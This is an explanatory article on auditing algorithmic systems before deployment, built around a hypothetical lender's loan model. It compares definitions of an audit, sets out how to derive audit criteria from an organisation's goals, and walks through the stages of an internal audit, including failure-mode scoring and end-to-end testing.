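# Algorithm auditing before deployment: what a formal audit involves, how it scales with risk and how it serves an organisation's goals

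## What an algorithm audit is

An algorithm audit is a structured examination of an algorithmic system against stated criteria, ending in a conclusion someone can act on. Regulators, consultancies, universities, campaign groups and newspapers all do work called algorithm auditing, but they disagree about who may do it and what it must include.

A hypothetical lender illustrates what an audit can examine. Its loan officers currently decide every application for a personal loan, but it is about to give that decision to a machine-learning model, a program that learns its rules from patterns in past cases instead of having a programmer write them. The model's training data are the lender's records of old loans, which show what each borrower put on the form and whether they repaid. For each new applicant, the model produces a score that estimates the chance of repayment. The system also includes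 the online form, the cut-off score below which the lender refuses, the letter sent to the applicant and the staff who handle complaints. Deployment is the day the system starts to decide real applications. Until then, it turns no one away, and the lender can still change any part of it.

### One definition, two wordings

Koshiyama, Kazim and Treleaven (2022), in *Algorithm Auditing*, define the practice as "assessing, mitigating, and assuring" an algorithm's legality, ethics and safety. Holistic AI's glossary entry *AI Auditing*, dated February 2021, uses the same wording. *Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues, 2024), published in Royal Society Open Science, replaces "mitigating" with "monitoring". It adds that auditors do this work by building in "socio-technical interventions" (changes to people and procedures as well as to code) that manage and monitor risk.

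The 2024 paper still includes mitigation among the activities of an audit and lists techniques for it at length, although the new wording seems to leave it out. Monitoring was not new, since the 2022 article already included real-time tracking of bias among the tasks at deployment. The new wording shifts the emphasis from mitigation to monitoring. A lender can finish mitigating before release, but monitoring has no natural end, so under the 2024 wording the audit continues while the system is in use. This is usually called continuous auditing when the checks come at short intervals.

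Both versions divide the work into the same four activities. *Development* is building the system and, in the 2024 text, documenting it as well. Koshiyama and colleagues include it because they want the auditor to examine how the system was made, including staff training. *Assessment* is evaluating how the algorithm behaves and what it can do. For the lender, this might mean comparing refusal rates for men and women with similar incomes and debts. *Mitigation* is improving what the algorithm produces, for instance by retraining the model on better records. *Assurance* is declaring that the system conforms to standards, practices or regulations set beforehand. The authors warn that this declaration covers only what was in the audit framework, so a system can pass while breaking a law that the framework left out.

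Safety, legality and ethics are separate tests, and a system can pass one while failing another. Safety, the most technical of the three, covers whether the system works reliably, resists tampering and avoids doing harm when something goes wrong. The 2024 paper also includes accuracy here. A system that works well may still breach its legal duties. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, give the case of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" while its collection of face data drew legal action in California, Illinois and the European Union. Ethics adds the commitments an organisation has taken on beyond the law. Where the law allows it, the invented lender could approve people whom it expects to repay only by falling behind on their rent. The model would be accurate and the loans lawful, but a lender that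 had promised not to profit from hardship would have failed by its own standard. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, make the same point with a power plant that runs without interruption but pollutes constantly.

### Two rival definitions

Koshiyama and colleagues define an audit by what auditors do. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) instead define it as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with accountability as the aim. The target must be concrete, ideally a system in real use, so a study of a toy model that the researchers trained themselves does not qualify. The expectations may be as general as a set of published principles or as specific as the "four-fifths" rule for hiring tools, a numerical threshold for comparing how often different groups are selected. Accountability means that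 the result should inform a judgement with consequences. Under these fairly broad conditions, the group found 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, and concluded that only some of the audits they reviewed led to the accountability the auditors wanted.

A stricter model comes from financial auditing, where an outside accountant gives an opinion on a company's books. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) propose a "criterion audit", an independent external evaluation of whether a system meets the requirements of a law or other normative framework. Each criterion must be a condition that the auditor can observe or verify, and must be clear enough to permit an unambiguous opinion on whether the system meets it. For example, "The lender has calculated approval rates for each group in the data and can justify its choice of groups"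 might qualify, whereas "The lender treats applicants fairly" would not. Lam and colleagues also want the criteria to be public, the auditors to have standardised training and accreditation, and at least part of the result to be published.

Practice is far behind this. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) use aerospace auditing as their benchmark. Aerospace auditors are independent and external, follow a standard, and test the whole system when the faults they are looking for arise at that level. The paper reviews 58 publications on AI audits that extend beyond the model to the things around it. Of these, 65.5% proposed or conceptualised a way of auditing rather than applying an existing one.

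### Whether an internal review counts

Suppose the lender gives the job to its own risk department, whose staff had no part in building the model. Birhane and colleagues accept that this can be an audit, provided that the reviewers are adequately separate from the builders. Lam and colleagues would class it as self-assessment, along with the work of an outside contractor who lacks robust safeguards against conflicts of interest. Koshiyama and colleagues allow for both internal and external audits. Their 2024 paper names internal auditing, in which the auditor sees every detail of the model, as the appropriate oversight for a self-driving vehicle.

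The disagreement is harder to follow because researchers define "external" differently. Birhane and colleagues call an auditor *internal* if there is any contract with the organisation under audit (the auditee), and *external* only if there is none. By their definition, an accountancy firm that the lender hires is an internal auditor, while Lam and colleagues would call the same firm external if strict enough safeguards were in place. A company's brochure may therefore describe an audit as "external" even if the company paid for it, so readers have reason to check who paid.

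There is a good argument for having insiders audit a system before deployment. Raji, Smart and colleagues point out that outside audits tend to come after release, when the system has already affected people, and that outsiders can often reach only the model's outputs. Employees can examine the training data and earlier versions of the model, and they can advise dropping the project while that is still cheap. But their employer may not let them say so. Raji, Xu and colleagues recall that Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked critiques of large language models, which later proved central to its product plans. For the most capable general-purpose AI systems, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "audit" in *Frontier AI Auditing* for assessments by third parties with deep access to non-public information. Otherwise, they argue, companies are "grading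 their own homework", with safety staff under pressure to narrow the scope or sign off early.

These positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because they concern different readers of the audit. The lender's managers need to know whether to release the system, and a competent, separate internal team may well be best placed to tell them. An applicant or a regulator has no particular reason to believe that team, so the independence rules matter much more for them.

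### Whether the auditor may also fix the system

Koshiyama and colleagues treat mitigation and assurance as parts of one process. In their account of an audit with full access, the auditor examines the system and writes a report recommending repairs, the system is rebuilt, and "another audit" then checks that the rebuilt system reaches its targets. They also assume that the auditor may require a particular repair.

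The problem arises in the second audit, when an auditor who told the lender to remove postcodes from the model tests whether that cured the bias, and so is judging his own advice. Lam and colleagues list rules against selling other services to an audit client among the possible safeguards. They also suggest that auditors who run the tests themselves may lack the distance to judge how good those tests were. They prefer to have the auditee do the testing and the auditor check the evidence, though they acknowledge that direct testing may be a better guard against rubber-stamping.

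Financial auditing has faced the same tension for decades. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, notes that since the 1980s companies have expected their auditors to advise on running the business as well as check its accounts, and that audits presuppose independence yet work best when the two sides cooperate. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, address this by separating two terms: *audit* for retrospective and rather punitive work, and *assurance* for constructive work with the developers throughout a system's life. That reverses the usage of Koshiyama and colleagues, for whom assurance is the declaration at the end. The narrower sense of assurance matters for the lender's release decision. In that sense, it is a declaration, with a stated degree of confidence, that the system meets given criteria.

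A workable division is for the auditor to report which criterion failed and by how much, and for the lender's engineers to choose the remedy. The auditor can then return and test the remedy without a stake in the result. If the auditor designed the remedy, somebody else should sign the declaration.

Both groups also had a commercial interest in how auditing was defined, though that doesn't make either definition wrong. In 2022, Koshiyama and Kazim gave their affiliation as University College London and Holistic AI. *5 Q's for Emre Kazim, COO and Co-Founder of Holistic AI* (Behrens, 2022) describes Holistic AI as a London-based algorithm auditing company that the two men founded. The company sells bias audits of hiring tools and a risk-management platform, so a definition that joins auditing to mitigation and monitoring fits what it sells. Most of the people behind the criterion audit work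 at BABL AI and have performed such audits commercially, so a definition that requires trained outside auditors suits them too.

### Benchmarks, impact assessments, red teams and certificates

Bogen (2025) complains in *Assessing AI* that people use "audit", "impact assessment", "red teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. The terms are easier to distinguish by what each process produces.

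A benchmark test runs the model on a fixed set of cases and scores the results, but the score alone doesn't determine whether the model is good enough for lending. *Audit Cards* (2025) treats this kind of test as the evaluation that takes place during an audit, and the audit as the formal process around it. An impact assessment is open-ended and produces a list of possible harms, usually in order of priority. Organisations commonly carry it out on themselves. The lender, for example, might ask what happens to refused applicants who turn to more expensive credit. Lam and colleagues distinguish it from an audit because an audit has to reach an outcome such as pass or fail. An audit can still review such an assessment. Under their criteria for New York City's law on hiring tools, the company must have completed a risk assessment, and the auditor judges whether it was adequate.

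In red teaming, testers look for weaknesses by acting as attackers and trying to make the system misbehave, for example by inventing an employment history that wins a loan. Bogen notes that red teaming can be used to discover unforeseen harms, which requires a broad range of testers who are free to explore, or to test a particular safeguard, which may require specialists and a fixed protocol. In either case, finding no weaknesses does not show that the system meets a standard. Koshiyama and colleagues describe certification as confirmation that a system, an organisation or an individual engineer has satisfied a given set of standards. Certification is separate from auditing, since an audit can end without a certificate and a certified engineer can build a model that no one has audited.

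### Hard cases

Suppose the lender announces that its model is 90 per cent accurate on old loans. This is not an audit under any of the definitions, because the lender produced the figure itself and had set no level at which the model would have failed. The figure may also be uninformative, since a model that approved everybody would score the same if nine in ten past borrowers repaid. An auditor could use the figure as evidence after checking how the lender calculated it.

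A consultant's checklist is a borderline case. Koshiyama and colleagues accept checklists at the lowest of their seven levels of access to a system, so they would probably count it as an audit. Birhane and colleagues would ask whether the consultant was independent of the builders and whether anyone would be accountable for the result. A checklist based on documents can still qualify, because the criterion audit also relies heavily on documents, but the auditor in a criterion audit then verifies them, for instance by watching a calculation being repeated. A question like "Do you have a fairness policy?" encourages box-ticking, which is why Raji, Smart and colleagues advise against yes/no questions. If the lender can fail the items and the consultant has checked the evidence, the checklist is an audit, though a limited one. It can still be undermined if the client controls publication, and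 Raji, Xu and colleagues cite as a sign of this the conflicted reporting on an audit of the hiring-software firm HireVue by the consultancy ORCAA.

Researchers disagree most sharply about whether the journalist's test counts as an audit. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) applies the term to the news organisation ProPublica's outside examination of an algorithm that predicts reoffending, and Birhane and colleagues also include journalism. Lam and colleagues exclude tests done without formal access to the system, though they grant that such tests can expose serious flaws. They add that journalists themselves usually call their work analyses or investigations. Mökander's history explains much of the split. Financial audits exist to provide assurance, which requires access and an official opinion. Social scientists use "audit study" for a field experiment, often one designed to expose discrimination.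 In a well-known American example, researchers sent employers similar résumés under different names, and those with white-sounding names drew 50 per cent more callbacks. A reporter who sent the lender matched applications under different names would be working in that second tradition, and could learn a great deal about its refusals without seeing the code. But the reporter could do this only once the system was live and taking applications. Before deployment, only people to whom the lender gives access can audit the model.

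## Turning an organisation's goals into audit criteria

Even with access to the lender's system, an auditor can't begin until somebody says what the model is for and what would count as failure. The lender could use the same score to refuse loan applications, or only to choose which borrowers get a reminder before a payment is due. A wrong score would deny somebody a loan in the first case, but only cause a needless text message in the second.

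Raji, Smart and colleagues take the same idea from medical devices, where the "intended use" determines how strict the controls must be. A tongue depressor is in the lowest risk class and a deep brain implant is in the highest. They note that an image-recognition algorithm's risks can differ drastically depending on whether it looks for cats or tumours. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* applies this idea to large language models, which are hard to audit mainly because people use them for so many purposes. It recommends auditing one use at a time, starting where the stakes are highest.

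The organisation's own goals are the usual place to look for audit criteria, though they rarely arrive in a form that anyone could test.

### Writing down what the system is for

Koshiyama and colleagues propose a "statement of intention", in which the designer would set out in advance what the algorithm aims to achieve and how it serves the people it makes decisions about. Others could then judge whether it performed as intended. The proposal takes up only a few lines of their 2024 paper and comes without a template. Its most useful requirement is that the statement be written in advance, because a lender that wrote one after seeing the test results could describe whatever the model happened to do well.

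In its statement, the lender might say that the model estimates whether an applicant will repay a personal loan out of ordinary income, so that the lender can decide applications quickly and consistently. The lender might also rule out using the score to set interest rates or chase debts.

A statement of intention covers one system, but many organisations have also published principles for all of their AI. Raji and colleagues cite a count of at least 63 public and private initiatives that had produced such principles, and they accept the criticism that these tend to be vague and hold nobody to account. They propose using the principles anyway because there are no agreed standards. In their framework for internal audits, the auditors check before deployment whether the system fits the company's declared principles. Their example is an invented consultancy building a smile detector for photo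 booths. The auditors apply its principle of fairness and non-discrimination by asking whom the detector would fail, which includes, for example, people with autism and people whose culture expects a straight face in photographs.

The audit needs its own goal, just as the system does. Bogen, writing for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights organisation, advises scoping each assessment to a defined set of goals. She sorts these goals into informing people about a system's characteristics and risks, evaluating whether the system or its safeguards are adequate, communicating with people who have a stake in it, and changing what organisations do. A narrow test with a pass mark suits the lender's release decision, because managers would find a clear failure hard to ignore. But such a test will seldom reveal a harm that nobody had anticipated, and Bogen warns against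 pursuing specific tests at the expense of broader inquiry. The lender would do better to start with open questions and then narrow them.

### From a goal to a criterion

Together, these proposals and some advice from practitioners suggest setting audit criteria in this order: the purpose, the people affected, the ways the system could fail, the measure, the threshold, the person responsible, and the consequence of failing. The purpose comes from the statement of intention.

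The Ethical Matrix is one tool for listing the concerns of each affected group. An article in MIT Sloan Management Review traces it to a framework by the bioethicist Ben Mepham. In the lender's matrix, an applicant with irregular earnings might worry that the online form has no place to explain them. Someone already deep in debt may have more to fear from an approval than from a refusal. The complaints staff need to be able to explain decisions they did not make, and the shareholders want the loans repaid. Listing concerns by group reveals conflicts, since a lower cut-off score would please some of these people and hurt others. The article recommends including affected communities in the discussion and keeping it non-technical so that they can take part. Without them, the lender's staff would have to guess at their concerns.

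The next task is to work out how the system could fail these people. In *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, Hasan, Brown and colleagues draw on four years of assessing systems for clients. They first collect as many possible harms as they can from research, press reports and conversations with users and developers, without judging any of them. They then rank the harms by multiplying the size of each by its likelihood, and do the same for the closest alternative without AI. For the lender, that alternative is its loan officers. If officers wrongly refuse people as often as the model does, wrongful refusal is a weaker reason to prefer the officers, but it is still a harm worth reducing. The comparison should also cover who gets hurt. Hasan and colleagues point out that driverless cars might hit fewer pedestrians overall but more in particular neighbourhoods.

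They do all this before testing for bias, so that the tests look for the harms that matter. Once the client agrees to the resulting list of tests, the scope stays fixed, so the client can't drop a test that is going badly.

Choosing a measure involves a judgement about values, even though it looks technical. Raji and colleagues give the example of a tool that screens reports of child abuse. A false alarm may separate a family that could have recovered, while a missed case may leave a child injured or dead. No statistic can settle how many false alarms are worth one missed case. The lender has a milder version of this problem, because a single accuracy figure counts refusing a good borrower and lending to a bad one as equal mistakes, and somebody has to decide whether they are.

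Setting the threshold is harder still. Bogen advises evaluators to define the acceptable range before they run the test. Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask how close to equal a model's performance across groups must be, but they don't give an answer, noting only that safety engineers usually define a level below which a risk is tolerable. An organisation's threshold depends partly on its *risk appetite*, the amount of risk it will accept in pursuit of its goals. Koshiyama and colleagues list risk appetite among the factors that settle trade-offs, such as between accuracy and privacy, along with the use, the legal jurisdiction and the organisation's values. *Risk mitigation in algorithmic accountability* (Unceta, Nin and Pujol, 2020), a study of mortgage-default prediction, lists the choices that the international standard ISO 31000 gives an organisation facing a risk, which include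 dropping the activity, reducing the risk, sharing it with another party, and accepting it to pursue an opportunity.

Talking about risk appetite can obscure who bears the risk. The lender mostly risks its own money when it tolerates a certain share of unpaid loans. But if it tolerates serious errors in 1% of decisions, 100 in every 10,000 applicants may get the wrong answer, and those applicants had no say in setting the 1% limit.

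Finally, a criterion needs somebody responsible for it and a consequence if the system fails. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) recommends a named "steward" from senior management, working with a diverse committee. It also tells organisations to suspend a biased algorithm they can't improve. The lender should decide the consequence before the test, when nobody knows whose work will fail it.

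For the lender, the procedure might produce these three criteria:

| | Serious errors | Approval gap | Reasons for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Decide applications correctly under the lender's rules | Give each group a fair chance of a loan | Let people understand and challenge a refusal |
| **People affected** | All applicants | The group with the lower approval rate | Refused applicants, complaints staff |
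| **Way to fail** | A wrong or misread fact changes the decision | The system refuses one group far more often | The letter gives a reason that nobody can check or act on |
| **Measure** | Share of decisions with a serious error, found on manual file review | Approval rate of the worse-off group divided by the other group's | Share of refusals with a usable reason |
| **Threshold** | At most 1% | At least 0.8 (illustrative) | Every refusal |
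| **Person responsible** | Head of lending | Head of compliance | Head of customer service |
| **If it fails** | No release until a fix passes a fresh review | No release until a fix passes a repeat test | No release until new letters pass a check |

In these criteria, a serious error is one that led to the wrong decision, as judged by a reviewer who reads the whole file and applies the lender's rules. An unpaid loan is not in itself an error, since a borrower may lose a job after a sound approval. A reason is usable if the applicant can check it or act on it, as with "Your repayments would exceed a third of your income" but not "Your score was too low".

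The 0.8 means that if the lender approves 60% of one group, it must approve at least 48% of the other. This is the "four-fifths" rule from American employment guidance. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes how the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission expects the acceptance rate for any group to be at least 80% of the rate for the most accepted group. Because the rule comes from employment guidance, it doesn't automatically apply to lending, and the lender's lawyers must check what the law requires where it operates. They should also check whether the lender may legally adjust its approvals to meet the threshold. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) warns that equalising rates between groups can mean treating otherwise similar people differently, which the law sometimes prohibits.

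### When the goal itself is the fault

A system can meet every criterion drawn from its goal and still do harm if the goal is wrong. The best-known case comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to pick patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools were then scoring about 200 million people in the United States each year.

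Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues worked with a large academic hospital and had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records, which outside researchers rarely get together. Their main sample was 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, observed from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so the same score corresponded to different levels of illness.

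The programme was meant for people who needed care, but the algorithm predicted how much they would cost. This was a reasonable choice, since sick people generally cost more and one aim of the programme was to save money. The algorithm also predicted costs well. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995, so an auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would have found little wrong. But Black patients cost about $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers point to barriers to getting care and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. The algorithm did not use race as an input, but this did not prevent the problem.

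To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, this raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a separate experiment, they used the hospital's data to train new models that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The model that predicted chronic conditions was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model that predicted cost.

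The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Working with the researchers, it then tried a target that combined health with cost. This cut the number of excess chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with White patients at the same score, by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues built their later playbook around this problem. They distinguish the *ideal target*, which is what the algorithm ought to predict, from the *actual target*, which is the variable in the data that it does predict. In their work with dozens of organisations, they found a mismatch between the two far more often than they found an algorithm that had the right target but predicted it poorly. They argue that no automated check will reveal the mismatch, because the ideal target isn't in the data and a person has to state it. They give the example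 of finance, where datasets have no variable called "creditworthiness" and builders use proxies such as income.

The lender has the same problem. Under its statement of intention, borrowers should repay out of ordinary income, but its records show only whether they repaid. A borrower who repays by falling behind on the rent therefore counts as a success, and the model will learn to approve more people like that. None of the three criteria would detect this, because the file reviewers apply the lender's own rules, the approval ratio could still be even, and people who get a loan receive no refusal letter. To find the fault, somebody has to compare the model's target with the lender's purpose before testing starts, and perhaps ask some past borrowers how they managed to pay.

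### What one company found hard

The lender has one product and one model. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) follows a much bigger attempt at AstraZeneca, a pharmaceutical company with over 76,000 employees. *Ethics-based auditing* is the paper's term for checking an organisation's conduct against a set of principles. AstraZeneca's board published its principles for data and AI in November 2020, and an outside professional-services firm audited the company against them in the last quarter of 2021.

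The researchers observed the company for 12 months. They sat in on weekly meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people. The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours. The auditors reviewed the company's governance as a whole and looked in depth at selected projects, mostly through interviews and documents. They examined no source code, datasets or model outputs. This surprised some staff, one of whom remarked, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

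Much of AstraZeneca's difficulty was in deciding which systems the principles applied to, before any question of ethics arose. The audit staff feared that a narrow definition of AI would let risks go unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would burden methods they had used for years. The company settled on a list of examples. A routine statistical test during data analysis was out of scope, but an automated test that helped assign patients to the arms of a clinical trial was in scope. The company still had no full inventory of its systems, so the auditors relied on the business to choose which projects they examined.

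Departments also understood risk differently. Research staff tended to think of harm to patients, while commercial staff tended to think of money and contracts. The company spent over six months drawing up the principles and another year embedding them, but by the time of the audit, parts of the organisation still hadn't heard of the document that explained them. For systems bought from suppliers, neither the company nor the auditors could fully see the training data, so the principle about using inclusive datasets was hard to check.

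Measuring success was also difficult, and the wording of the principles probably made it harder. Under fairness, the company's compliance document includes the commitment "We endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets". A company could hardly fail to meet this, because it sets no measure of inclusiveness and no threshold. The auditors used open questions instead of yes/no checklists, and Mökander and Floridi thought the best moments came when staff and auditors argued about how to measure a property such as fairness. They conclude that the main purpose of metrics in such work is to prompt deliberation and inform design, not to decide whether a system is "ethical". That may suit a review of a company's processes, but it is too loose for a release decision, where the lender has to be able to reject a system.

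The study's discussion of risk appetite is more useful to the lender. A company that develops drugs can't simply err on the side of caution, because delaying a useful system may also harm patients, so the researchers recommend defining and controlling risk appetite for each project. They acknowledge that the study has limits. AstraZeneca funded the lead author's doctoral studentship, and the researchers described the difficulties of auditing without measuring whether the audit changed how any AI system behaved. The study is therefore good evidence of the resources such an audit requires and the difficulties it runs into, but it doesn't show that the audit makes systems safer.

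### Whether the audit only certifies the goals

The health-care case suggests an objection to this approach. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that an audit which begins after an institution has chosen the objective "may certify an unequal policy with impressive technical documentation". They base this on the study by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, but wrongly attribute the rise from 17.7% to 46.5% to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. That rise came from the simulated swap of patients. The smaller rise in the retraining experiment is enough to support their point.

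Defenders of auditing against an organisation's own principles can reply that the law still sets a minimum standard. Mökander and Axente (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, say that ethics-based auditing covers what an organisation ought to do beyond existing regulation, and that the two reinforce each other. On this view, the lender may choose its own ambitions, but the audit criteria must include its legal duties whether or not they serve its goals. Affected people can raise the minimum further. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review of a proposed system, and they accept that the review may lead to the system being cancelled.

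This reply works only where the law covers the harm and affected people have some power over the criteria. In the health-care case, researchers found the fault because they had unusual access to the data, and by then the algorithm was in use across the country. Patients could hardly have objected to a choice of target they knew nothing about. The legal routes for consulting them are also weak. Ragnedda and Ruiu note that the European Union's AI Act encourages affected groups to participate in assessments of effects on fundamental rights only "where appropriate". Internal auditors are a poor substitute for this consultation because they share their employer's interests.

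Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that every consequential audit should establish who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. They see the objective as already a policy choice, so they want auditors to record who made it and what alternatives were considered, not to make policy themselves.

The objection therefore holds against an audit whose criteria all come from the organisation, and is a reason to take some criteria from elsewhere. The lender could easily do this by inviting a debt-advice charity and some past applicants to comment on the statement of intention and propose a criterion of their own. They would quite likely ask how many borrowers repay by going without something else, the failure that the lender's own three criteria don't cover.

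## The steps of an audit before deployment

Once the lender has settled its three criteria, its auditors can start work. They belong to the risk department and had no part in building the system, so they are the kind of team Raji and colleagues designed their framework for. The framework has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Reflection includes the plan for repairs, so follow-up isn't a separate stage, but a failed test can start a round of repairs and new tests that takes longer than all the work before it.

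Each stage produces documents, some written by the auditors, some by the engineers and product managers, and a few by both sides together. Raji and colleagues warn that the process is "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". They illustrate it with invented clients and report no trial in a real company, so their paper explains how to run an audit but provides no evidence of how well one works.

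### Scoping and mapping

Scoping begins with the system's purpose. The product team supplies a requirements document and the company's declared principles. The auditors interact very little with the system at this stage. They look at similar systems, in the company or at competitors, for harms worth investigating. They then write an ethical review of the proposed use and a social impact assessment, which describes how the system might change people's lives and how severe the harms could be. Raji and colleagues also want an ethics board to review the proposal and record its views, as boards in biomedical research do. They suggest asking reviewers for a preliminary opinion and then whether they might come to regret it.

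A project can end at this step, before any testing, because good test results can't justify a use that conflicts with the organisation's principles. The lender's project continues, but the debt-advice charity asks how many borrowers repay their loans by falling behind on rent. Nobody in the meeting knows, so the auditors record the question as a risk to investigate.

In the mapping stage, the auditors find out who built each part of the system and how the parts fit together, still without running any tests. They list the people involved and what each contributed, map the development process, read the files on earlier versions and interview the developers. The interviews matter because, as Raji and colleagues note from research on safety engineering, decisions that are each correct in their own context can fail in combination. The audit may stall here if the developers won't cooperate or the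 people who made the important choices have left.

At the lender, the team that built the online form let applicants state their income by the week, month or year, because people think about their pay in different ways. The team that built the model assumed monthly figures, because loan officers had always converted incomes before filing them. Both choices were sensible, but neither team can tell the auditors whether anything now converts the figures. If nothing does, the model will treat a weekly wage of 500 as 500 a month, and a yearly salary of 24,000 as 24,000 a month.

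### Scoring the possible failures

The auditors now decide which possible failures to test first. Raji and colleagues recommend *failure mode and effects analysis*, a standard tool in safety engineering. The analysis starts in the mapping stage, guides the tests and is then updated with their results. The team goes through the system part by part, lists the ways each part could fail (the failure modes) and records the effect of each failure. In a common version, the team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and how hard it is to detect, with 10 the worst, and multiplies the three scores. The failures with the highest products get attention first.

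Three rows from the lender's analysis might look like this:

| Possible failure | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model counts weekly or yearly income as monthly | 8 | 5 | 6 | 240 |
| A borrower repays by falling behind on the rent | 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 |
| The form loses an applicant's answers, which the applicant must type again | 3 | 9 | 7 | 189 |

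The two failures that score 189 are both hard to detect, because the lender's records show the first borrower as a success and applicants who give up on the form leave no application behind. But a borrower who falls behind on the rent can lose their home, while retyping a form takes ten minutes. The two failures get the same score because the ratings are multiplied, so a high frequency makes up for a low severity.

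The scores are rankings. A severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3, but multiplying the scores treats it as three times as bad, which nobody has established. Better detection can also lower the product before it reduces any harm. If the lender began surveying borrowers about their rent, difficulty of detection might fall from 7 to 2 and the product from 189 to 54, but just as many borrowers would be in arrears until the lender acted on the answers.

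Raji and colleagues use a risk chart instead of this multiplication. It combines likelihood with severity and labels each risk high, mid or low. This removes the detection problem, but a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance could still both be labelled "mid". A simple safeguard is to look at severity first and investigate every failure at or above a chosen level, whatever the product of its scores. If the lender sets that level at 8, the auditors must investigate both the income error and the rent arrears.

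No scoring method helps with a failure that nobody has listed. Raji and colleagues therefore want the team to also ask open "what if...?" questions, and they mention the criticism that governance based only on risk analysis failed to anticipate the 2008 financial crisis.

### Collecting the documents

"Artifact" here means any record that the development work should have produced. The auditors draw up a checklist of these records, and the product team supplies them. The two most important are the datasheet and the model card. A *datasheet* describes a dataset, including how it was collected and whom it covers. A *model card* describes a model's intended use, its performance for different groups and its known limits.

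These documents can reveal a fault before any testing. In the smile-detector example, the datasheet shows that 77.8% of the people in the photographs are 45 or younger, which gives the auditors a reason to check how well the detector works on older faces. The lender's datasheet shows that the training records cover only applicants whom loan officers approved, since nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The model has therefore learned nothing directly about refused applicants.

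Missing paperwork can stop the audit, because the checklist confirms that the required documents are complete before the review continues. Raji and colleagues note that records are sometimes scattered across teams or missing, and that in some cases the auditors can either require the product team to write them retrospectively or write them without the team. It is safer for the product team to write them, because an auditor who reconstructs the reasons for a design choice may make the decision look more orderly than it was.

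### Testing the whole system

The auditors do most of their testing in the fourth stage, using the failure analysis to decide the order. Raji and colleagues expect the tests to differ greatly between systems. They favour adversarial testing, in which the auditors choose inputs to provoke the failures on their list. The auditors would test the child-abuse screening tool on a range of invented profiles, varying details that correlate with race or poverty. The stage produces a set of test results and the risk chart.

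The lender's auditors take 2,000 recent applications that loan officers have already decided. They enter each one in the new online form exactly as the applicant wrote it and follow it through to the decision letter, which they don't post. The system fails all three criteria. Reviewers who read the files find 46 serious errors, a rate of 2.3% against a limit of 1%. In 29 of these cases, the model treated weekly or yearly pay as monthly. The system approves 62% of one group and 45% of the other, a ratio of 0.73 against a required minimum of 0.8. One refusal letter in 20 gives no reason beyond a low score.

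Testing the model alone on the lender's old records would have missed the income error, because loan officers had already converted those figures. Davis and colleagues reviewed audits designed to find faults of this kind, which they call system integration failures. These are breakdowns in how components, systems and the people responsible for them work together. Their opening example is the Boeing 737 MAX 8, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had changed the aircraft's control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked the training to counter its errors.

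The researchers selected their 58 publications from 4,259 documents. They found that integration faults can arise between the parts of one system, between a system and the setting in which people use it, and between separate AI systems. The lender's income error is a fault between parts. If complaints staff treated the score as beyond question, the fault would lie between the system and its setting. Faults between separate AI systems are a growing concern as companies build on models they rent from others. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which no test of Claude's answers would have predicted. The loss disrupted service for more than 60 accounts.

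Even the audits in this collection rarely looked for such faults. Of the documents, 69% covered technical performance, but only 10.3% covered compatibility (whether the connections between parts work properly) and 6.9% covered oversight (whether somebody has clear authority over the system's decisions). Some treated a model's accuracy as the accuracy of the whole system. Only about a quarter discussed involving outside suppliers, who may hold the information that an auditor needs.

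The review's search ended in November 2024, and it counts what publications discuss. It can't show how often AI systems fail at the points where their parts connect, or how many failures an integration audit would prevent. The case for such audits comes mostly from aviation and other industries where they are routine. The lender can apply this lesson with little effort by testing the whole process from application form to decision letter, since that is what an applicant will experience.

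### Repairs and the loop they start

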